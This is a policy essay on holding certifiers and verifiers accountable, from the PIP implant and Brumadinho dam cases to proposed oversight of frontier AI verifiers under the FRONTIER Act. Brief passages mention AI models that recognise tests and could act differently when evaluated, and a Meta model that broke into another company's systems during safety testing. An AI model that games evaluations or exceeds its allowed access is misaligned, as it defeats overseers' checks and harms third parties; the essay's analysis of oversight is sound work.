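- Notified bodies exist to protect patients, but national law decides whether patients can sue them, as Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain.

Schmitt lost her case that June because the German courts saw no evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. But in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the Federal Court of Justice held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German law, and sent that case back to a lower court.

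French courts have disagreed with one another as well as with the German ones:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV Rheinland met its obligations; some 1,700 women must repay their compensation |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Overturns the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | TÜV Rheinland is liable; €3,000 for each of more than 13,000 women |
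| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV Rheinland was negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women |
| February 2023 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | 13 women receive an average of €16,555 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Overturns part of the February 2021 ruling |
| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | A certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have exposed the defect |

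The judges differed mainly over what a careful certifier would have noticed. In 2021 the Aix court pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). American organic certifiers now do a similar check, comparing what a farm grew with what it sold. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it could not have detected the fraud within the task the rules gave it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. This argument has some force, because a certifier that is not required to check the purchase records will not see the discrepancy. But holding certifiers responsible only for warnings they happen to see gives them a reason not to look for any.

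The 2024 rulings move away from that defence. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that the court considered both unannounced visits and visits prompted by particular facts. But some women can no longer benefit because, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the court had already confirmed in early 2023 that certain groups could not bring claims.

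The EU also changed the rules for certifiers. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires these certifiers, called notified bodies, to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. This probably protects future patients better than the lawsuits do, since no appeal court held TÜV Rheinland responsible until 2021 (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

### The Brumadinho dam

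On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable for its owner, the mining company Vale.

*Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026), by ECCHR, a human rights group that filed a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD, describes the kind of pressure that economists' models predict. Several other firms had refused to certify the dam. Internal emails suggest that staff at TÜV SÜD's subsidiary feared Vale would end its other contracts with them if they refused too. According to the criminal investigation, they then relaxed the way they measured the dam's safety until the result reached the required figure. Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021) reported that TÜV SÜD said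 it was convinced it bore no legal responsibility and believed its subsidiary had followed Brazilian standards.

More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich court over the collapse of Vale's Brumadinho dam, which TÜV SÜD had certified as stable, according to their lawyers (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). The German judges have to apply Brazilian law, so a court-appointed expert spent much of a three-day hearing in May 2026 explaining it. The claimants must also show that the certificate made a difference. They argue that without it Vale would have had to restrict the mine and evacuate people. The court has not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable. On 1 December, Nascimento reported that the engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich (*Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade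 de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, 2026).

Criminal cases over the Brumadinho dam collapse are moving slowly too. A Brazilian court began trying 16 employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD in February 2026 and has scheduled hearings until May 2027. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reports that in June Brazil's Superior Court of Justice took up requests that could invalidate the case. Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation by early 2027, eight years after the collapse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

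### Can a legislature hand power to a private body?

Under the private non-delegation doctrine, American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. The doctrine's main source is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules competed with those who had to obey them.

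Congress tried again with a law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1940. A private body may therefore help regulate if it "functions subordinately" to a public agency, but courts still disagree about how much control the agency must have.

The main current dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's choice. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022, and Congress responded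 by letting the FTC change the Authority's rules. In its latest opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the Fifth Circuit accepts that this solved the problem with the Authority's rulemaking power.

Courts still disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and ask courts for injunctions without the FTC's prior approval. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the Fifth Circuit held in June 2026 that this is too late. It contrasted the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private regulator of stockbrokers and can enforce the rules itself, cancel that body's registration or remove its directors. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can control enforcement by writing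 rules about it. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the Authority intends to appeal the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

Both courts had to consider *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much the fund needs each quarter, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the decision. The Supreme Court treated the company as an adviser, so the case offers little guidance on a private body that acts first and answers to an agency later.

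### Would the FRONTIER Act's verifiers pass the test?

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives IVOs less power to coerce than the Horseracing Authority has:

| Power | Horseracing Authority | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Writes rules, which the FTC can change | Proposes its methods, which the Under Secretary of Commerce must approve |
| Obtaining information | Can issue subpoenas and conduct searches | The developer must give it access, but only attorneys general can seek penalties for a refusal |
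| Punishing a firm | Can impose fines and suspensions before the FTC reviews them | Can only refer the matter to officials |
| Stopping an activity | Can suspend people and seek injunctions | Only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model |

The Under Secretary can also revoke an IVO's licence, the kind of control the Fifth Circuit found missing in the horse racing case. IVOs would therefore probably pass even that court's test, unless the Supreme Court adopts a stricter one.

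Supporters' case is weakest on the finding itself, because the bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary overturn an IVO's conclusion that a developer's precautions are inadequate. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment, but the developer must still publish a summary and a redacted copy of the first report within 30 days. A damaging report could frighten customers and investors before any official has checked it. Supporters could answer that publishing an opinion is not a use of government power, and that the bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. Congress could avoid much of this argument by letting the Under Secretary correct a finding before publication.

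State courts can also strike down a private body's powers under their state's constitution, as the Texas Supreme Court did in 1997 with a private foundation that could charge cotton farmers to fight the boll weevil, an insect pest. Laws that automatically adopt future versions of a private standard, such as Nevada's law on payment-card security, are open to a similar objection because the private body can change the law without another vote by the legislature.

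### Can a firm challenge a refusal?

A firm that is denied a certificate can usually appeal to the certifier and then complain to the certifier's accreditor. If the firm goes to court, American judges generally ask whether the private body followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its decision, and they rarely substitute their own technical judgement for the body's. In 2001, for example, a federal appeal court upheld an accreditor's refusal to approve a college's interior design course.

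Antitrust law offers a stronger remedy when competitors have influenced the decision. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code, which most states had made law by 1971. That year, an executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He helped draft an enquiry to ASME about devices with a time delay, which a small rival, Hydrolevel, sold. The committee's chairman drafted a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe, and treated it as unofficial to avoid referring it to the other members. ASME's committee secretary signed the reply and sent it on ASME stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it against Hydrolevel. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although it had neither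 approved the scheme nor profited from it. Successful plaintiffs in such cases receive three times their losses, which gives standard setters good reason to supervise the volunteers on their committees.

The same could happen in AI, since engineers from competing developers help to write standards and sit on the working groups that advise California. If one developer arranged an interpretation of a standard that made a rival's safety method look deficient, the rival could cite *Hydrolevel* in a suit against both that developer and the standard setter.

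Government backing does not necessarily protect a private body from antitrust claims. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board had ordered beauticians and others to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists also sold. The Supreme Court held that a body controlled by people in the market it regulates shares the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it, which means that officials must examine the substance of its decisions and be able to veto them. IVOs controlled by developers could therefore face antitrust claims if the state appointed them but did not actively supervise them.

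European law can treat a private certifier much like a public authority if national law gives its certificate special force. In *Fra.bo* (2012), DVGW, a private German association, cancelled an Italian manufacturer's certificate for copper pipe fittings. German law presumed that fittings with DVGW's certificate were suitable, and fittings without it were almost impossible to sell. The EU's top court held that DVGW therefore had to respect the free movement of goods, a rule that normally binds governments, so the manufacturer could challenge DVGW's requirements as an unjustified trade barrier.

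Two later cases concern standards that private bodies write at the European Commission's request. In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over stone that swelled and cracked a Dublin youth centre, the EU court ruled that such standards are part of EU law, so it can interpret them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for four toy safety standards that people otherwise had to buy. The court held that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for secrecy. People affected by AI could use this precedent to see the standards that support the EU's AI Act. It would not give them access to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO sells, unless the EU gave that standard a similar legal role. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a non-profit could post private standards online once governments had made them law.

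### Should AI verifiers be immune?

The sponsors' own summary of the FRONTIER Act, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), does not mention the immunity the bill gives IVOs. The one exception is for "willful misconduct", a term whose definition the bill borrows from a law protecting makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. Victims would have to prove that the IVO acted:

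1. intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose
2. knowingly, without legal or factual justification
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit

An IVO that skipped half its tests to save money would be careless, perhaps reckless, but probably wouldn't meet all three conditions, while one that hid a dangerous result in exchange for a bribe might. Even then, victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence. They would have to show that their claim was highly probable, not just more likely true than not, as in an ordinary civil case. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had considered a request to dismiss the case, and the reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Victims might therefore have to describe deliberate wrongdoing before seeing the documents that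 could reveal it.

Defenders of the immunity can point out that no small verifier could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose an IVO has $5 million in assets, and careless work adds a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a $10 billion disaster. Full insurance for that added risk would cost at least $10 million a year, so the IVO would probably close or never open. Without insurance, it would go bankrupt after a disaster. Because it can lose only its $5 million, the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend only $5,000 a year on more careful work.

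This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but it does not justify removing all liability for carelessness. A law could require IVOs to carry a fixed amount of insurance and cap claims at that amount. With $100 million of cover, the same careless work would cost the insurer an expected $100,000 a year, which would give it a reason to examine the IVO's methods. The immunity also covers much smaller disasters than this example, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage or just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

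The bill also does not protect IVOs equally from both kinds of mistake. Its protection covers losses from a catastrophe, so it would not obviously stop a developer from suing over an unfairly harsh report that drove away customers. An IVO could then face more legal risk for being too strict than for being too lenient. A contract might exclude the developer's claim, but the bill does not require such a term.

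In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, welcomed the bill and called for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, they would be accountable mainly through their licences. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent facts, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring an IVO to correct its work, and would have to revoke its licence for serious failures.

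Losing a licence could deter an IVO more than a lawsuit would. With a yearly profit of $2 million and the discount factor used earlier, the licence is worth $18 million to the IVO, more than three times the assets in the example. If the IVO risked losing it only after a catastrophe, carelessness would have an expected cost of only $18,000 a year. If officials redid enough assessments to have a 10 per cent chance each year of catching careless work, the expected cost would rise to $1.8 million a year. Losing the licence is therefore a serious threat only if someone checks the IVO's work before a disaster, which the bill permits but does not require.

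Officials might also lack the means to check IVOs or the will to punish them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill provides no money for the new office. It also estimates that only about five developers would need an IVO. That may be enough work for only two or three IVOs, so revoking one licence could leave a developer without a verifier. Revocation would also not compensate victims, and the IVO's owners could let their staff apply again under another name unless the licensing rules prevented it.

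## Which arrangements could hold verifiers of frontier AI to account?

It is harder to check a verifier's work, or to replace a bad verifier, in frontier AI than in audits of food, pollution or company accounts, so remedies from those fields may need to be adapted for AI.

### What is different about frontier AI

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists six that joined a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which is chiefly a chip maker. A verifier that loses one of the other five as a client can hardly replace it.

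According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers already decide what verifiers see, and they grant access under a non-disclosure agreement for one release at a time. Two of the three authors were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST.

Many of the people who can test frontier models well work for developers or used to. Developers pay staff partly in shares, so a former employee who becomes an auditor may still own some. An auditor with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if their damning report lowered the share price by 5 per cent. There seem to be no published figures on how many verifiers hold such shares. A whole organisation can also have financial ties to a developer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn,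 who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, so the connection does not prove bias.

Test results go out of date quickly. Developers update their models' weights almost weekly, according to Ball, and models soon score so well on a fixed test that it no longer distinguishes between them.

A model may also behave differently during a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, but one that did could pass and still be unsafe, even if its developer and verifier were both honest. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official laboratory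 test and cut emissions only while it lasted. University researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to study records of a model's ordinary use, which the developer holds.

An incompetent verifier can do damage directly. In August 2026 Meta became the third large developer to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. According to press reports summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the model gained internet access because an outside evaluator, Irregular, set up the test wrongly. Catastrophes, by contrast, are too rare to show which verifiers are careless.

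### Five developers and three verifiers

Suppose three verifiers share five developers who are equally profitable as clients, so that two verifiers have two clients each and the third has one. Under the simple honesty condition, the probability that a lenient certificate is discovered must be at least the share of the verifier's profit that comes from one client.

| Arrangement | Share of profit from one developer | Chance of discovery needed |
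|---|---|---|
| A verifier with one developer | 100% | 100% |
| A verifier with two developers | 50% | 50% |
| A single verifier with all five | 20% | 20% |
| A verifier with two developers and 18 other clients of equal value | 5% | 5% |

Competition among verifiers makes this problem worse because it divides an already short list of clients. A single verifier would depend less on each developer, but nobody could replace it. Income from other business helps most in theory, but Arthur Andersen's Houston partners had reason to protect Enron even when the rest of the firm did not.

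Revoking a verifier's licence is also difficult if the others lack the staff to take on its clients. Suppose three verifiers serve five developers, and each has enough staff for two. If one loses its licence, the other two can serve only four developers. Officials would therefore have to choose between keeping a verifier they know to be bad, halting the fifth developer's releases, and letting that developer go unverified.

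### Letting a public body choose and pay

A public body could assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a fund that all developers contribute to. A developer that disliked a report then couldn't withhold the fee or switch verifiers. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this arrangement, although it also included backchecks and higher fees.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies voluntarily pool money for the assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would bring the first members together and supply the first capital. Verifiers would no longer depend on any one client for money, but they would still depend on the industry, which could stop paying into the fund.

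Nguyen and colleagues would separate the funding sources more strictly. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Developers would also sign agreements that tie several years of funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

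The expense is small by the industry's standards. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for mandatory verification spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $20 million assessment would add 0.6 per cent to that. Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law required only a study, and the board was never created.

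Random assignment also works better for interchangeable auditors than for AI verifiers. One verifier may understand biological weapons and another cyberattacks, so officials would have to match them to the work, and developers could lobby those officials. A verifier that receives clients regardless of its performance has little reason to improve, unless the fund pays more for accurate work, as it did in Gujarat's second year.

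### Repeating the tests

A government institute could repeat a random sample of a verifier's tests, as has been done to check Gujarat's auditors and Medicare's hospital inspectors. Verifiers would have to keep exact records of their tests, and developers would have to preserve a copy of each tested model, since the current version may differ by the time a test is repeated.

Some AI tests give different results each time by chance, but a large enough sample can allow for that. Suppose a verifier reports that 2 of 1,000 hostile prompts got past a model's safeguards, and the institute finds 15 using another 1,000 of the same kind. If both had tested equally well, the verifier's count would fall at least this far below the institute's about once in 850 comparisons. If the institute found only five, a gap at least that large would occur 23 per cent of the time, and it would be unfair to accuse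 the verifier.

Backchecks cannot settle whether a developer's management takes safety seriously. An institute can check whether the verifier interviewed the people it says it did, but two careful readers may still draw different conclusions from the interviews. Backchecks would therefore work best on technical tests, and a verifier that expected them might concentrate on those tests and neglect its other work. Repeating a test also cannot expose a fault that both testers share. For example, a model that recognises the verifier's test may also recognise the institute's copy.

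### Inspecting the auditors: the PCAOB

Brundage's "auditor of auditors" would copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies and sets their standards. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least every three years, reviewing their files on selected audits. It can fine firms or bar them from such audits. A levy on public companies and broker-dealers pays most of its costs, so it does not depend on auditors' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board and approves its rules and budget.

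Researchers have found several signs that it improved auditing:

- Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies on either side of this divide. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or had weak financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less.
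- Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.
- Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law, and that they were of lower quality than those that stayed.

None of these studies assigned inspections at random, and the 2002 law made many other changes at the same time. Still, the first comparison is hard to dismiss, because it compares cases where a government let inspectors in with cases where a government did not.

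Inspectors can be compromised as well. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let it review those files beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on staff exams. Surprise inspections work only if the plans stay secret, which is harder when the industry employs the inspectors' former colleagues.

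The PCAOB has also changed rapidly in 2026. In January the SEC approved a budget of $362 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4 per cent, CFO Dive reported. Inspections lost $6 million and enforcement $4 million, according to *A New Day at the PCAOB* by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer. The SEC removed four of the five board members (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*) and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of a Big Four accounting firm, as chair. In August the PCAOB was planning to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

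The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defended the cuts as a check on the PCAOB's considerable authority over audit firms and on "potentially excessive burdens" (CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026)). Critics think the PCAOB is becoming too lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect inspectors face pressure to overlook faults at the largest firms.

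PCAOB inspectors have recently found fewer deficient audits. In the *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a PCAOB board member treats this as a reason to spend less, but the number would also fall if inspectors were less thorough.

Not every change is lenient. Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which could let them examine more files (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). In November the PCAOB set up five enforcement units, one of them named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026). But it also proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The amended quality-control standard takes effect on 15 December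 (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

An AI equivalent of the PCAOB could read every file, because five developers producing two reports a year would generate only ten. It would need to pay well, because people who can judge frontier AI have lucrative alternatives. The SEC cut the PCAOB chair's salary by more than half, from $672,676. The body would also need a budget that a hostile administration could not easily cut.

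### Rotation and waiting periods

A law could make developers change verifiers every few years, or make verifiers change the people on each account. Rotation brings in someone who may notice what the last team overlooked. It also reduces what a verifier loses by offending a client. The verifier with two developers needed a 50 per cent chance of being caught to stay honest. If each developer must leave after three years and another takes its place, the required chance falls to about 14 per cent, using the same discount factor as before.

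The evidence from accounting on rotation is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese audits and found that partners corrected more of a client's figures in their last year before compulsory rotation, and that their successors also corrected more in their first year. Both results fit the idea that auditors take more care when a successor will soon see their work, or when they have just taken over a client. Changing the whole firm seems to have more drawbacks. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms, and Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there needed about 17 per cent more hours in the first year, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

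With three verifiers, a developer that has to rotate among them soon runs out of candidates, especially if one has advised the developer and cannot judge its own work. Five developers can also learn which verifiers are strict and avoid them when it is time to switch. Rotating the people within a verifier avoids some of these problems, but the verifier then needs several teams with scarce skills.

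Waiting periods between jobs address the risk that verifiers will favor a company they hope to work for, a problem that Cornaggia and colleagues found among credit analysts. But in AI, a year away may leave an expert badly out of date. Waiting periods also don't address shares, which a person can still own after a year. A rule could require auditors to sell their shares, but shares in private companies are hard to sell, and the sale may bring a large tax bill. Congress already lets federal officials who must sell conflicting investments postpone the tax, and it could do the same for licensed verifiers.

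### Publishing reports and hearing complaints

Outsiders were the first to raise concerns in most of the organic food cases, and leaked files exposed the reports at Delve. Critics of an AI verifier therefore need to be able to read its reasoning and have somewhere to file complaints. Publishing this reasoning is inexpensive, and it helps against harsh verifiers as well as lenient ones, because a developer can publicly point out weak arguments in it.

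The White House accord of September 2026 provides little of this. Its signatories promise internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)). It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would require publication, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the proposed rules.

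Full reports could teach criminals how to misuse a model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want officials to settle these levels before the first classified finding, since secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

In another compromise, the PCAOB publishes faults in individual audits but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. An AI supervisor could give verifiers the same deadline, though a year is a long time in AI. Under either compromise, readers would see only what the verifier chose to examine, and a complaints office can help only if it has staff to investigate.

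### Revoking a licence after a failure

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO generally loses its licence when a model it verified proves unsafe. This rule would cost little to run and would give an IVO something to lose. But a failure is weak evidence of carelessness when even good work leaves some risk. Suppose 80 per cent of verifiers are careful, and the models they verify have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, compared with 3 per cent for models verified by careless ones. Careful verifiers would then account for 57 per cent of the failures, so an automatic rule would remove more careful verifiers than careless ones.

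A supervisor could suspend the verifier and study its working papers before deciding. It would still need to be willing to act when few other verifiers could take over the work. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. Three years later, federal prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, but they accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of pursuing a conviction that might have left only three firms. If there were only three AI verifiers, officials would feel the same pressure sooner.

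### Licences for individual auditors

Licensing individual auditors could hold them to account even if their firm closed and reopened under another name. An auditor who signed a false report could lose their career, as accountants already can, and could cite that risk when refusing an employer who pressed them to sign.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to be a profession with stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for people who commit to working in it. Intelligence agencies use such scholarships to recruit people who could earn more in the private sector. Without stable careers in evaluation, evaluators may treat the work as a route to a job with a developer.

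Entry requirements can keep out good candidates without improving those who remain. John Barrios (2022) studied American states that raised the education needed for an accountant's licence to 150 hours of college credit. Fewer people entered the profession, including fewer strong candidates, and the newly licensed accountants were no better than before by the available measures. An exam for AI auditors would also be hard to set, because examiners would need to agree on what a competent auditor knows, and that may change before a candidate graduates. A licence that depends mainly on conduct, with a modest test of knowledge, would exclude fewer people from a very small pool of experts.

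### An industry body under public supervision

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The new body would work as follows:

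1. Benchmarks that it regularly updates would decide which models count as frontier models. Other models, such as most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
2. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive or bypass safeguards. It would start with tests made in consultation with developers and later write secret ones of its own.
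4. Once the process proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Most of the body's money would probably come from industry. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could organise "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

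Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed Hassabis's proposal (Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026)). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also want outside tests before release (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The Trump administration considered a similar plan (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). Officials drafted an executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled.

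A single compulsory body would stop developers shopping for a lenient verifier, and it could pay salaries that a government department cannot. But FINRA's record suggests that such a body may still leave many offenders working in the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public database, which deserves credit for making such research possible, and found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year.

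Nuclear power offers a more encouraging case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every American plant and grades it in private. Operators took the inspections seriously because another accident could have shut them all down, and because a federal regulator had the power to close plants. AI developers may also fear that one accident could shut them all down, but they compete much more directly than local electricity companies did.

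Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to issuers paying for their own credit ratings. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that such members' interests can move closer to the industry's over time. Hassabis's body would also hold great power over its funders' competitors. A benchmark could favour the methods of the largest developers, and an agreed slowdown could protect those developers' lead as well as the public. The public supervisor would therefore need authority to change the body's rules and overturn its decisions, as recent court cases on private regulators suggest.

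### Testing by the government itself

The government could test models directly, without a private verifier. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Public testers don't depend on developers' fees, can see classified intelligence about threats, and could take over testing if a private verifier lost its licence.

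A government that wants to supervise private verifiers needs people who could do the verification themselves. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting that ability decline. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, and the agency's staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

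Public testers can also fail. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework over developers that have not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Officials may have good reasons to hide individual test questions, but a developer cannot contest a standard it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials applied it evenly. An administration could also delay the models of a company it dislikes. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but would make vetting somewhat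 slower.

### Insurance instead of an auditor the developer pays

An essay in AI Frontiers proposes replacing audits that developers choose and pay for with compulsory liability insurance for harm their models might cause. Insurers would assess the risk, set the premiums, and lose money if they set them too low.

The Institute for Law and AI adds that insurance can correct some market failures. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their safety. A company that insures the whole street has reason to pay for the improvement because it would face fewer claims. An insurer that covered several AI developers might fund safety research that none of them would pay for alone.

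The argument for relying on insurers weakens as losses grow beyond what their policies cover. Suppose better checks would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, which would be worth $100 million a year to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would spend no more than $1 million a year on those checks, because that is all they would save it. Many insurers don't want even modest AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots (Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

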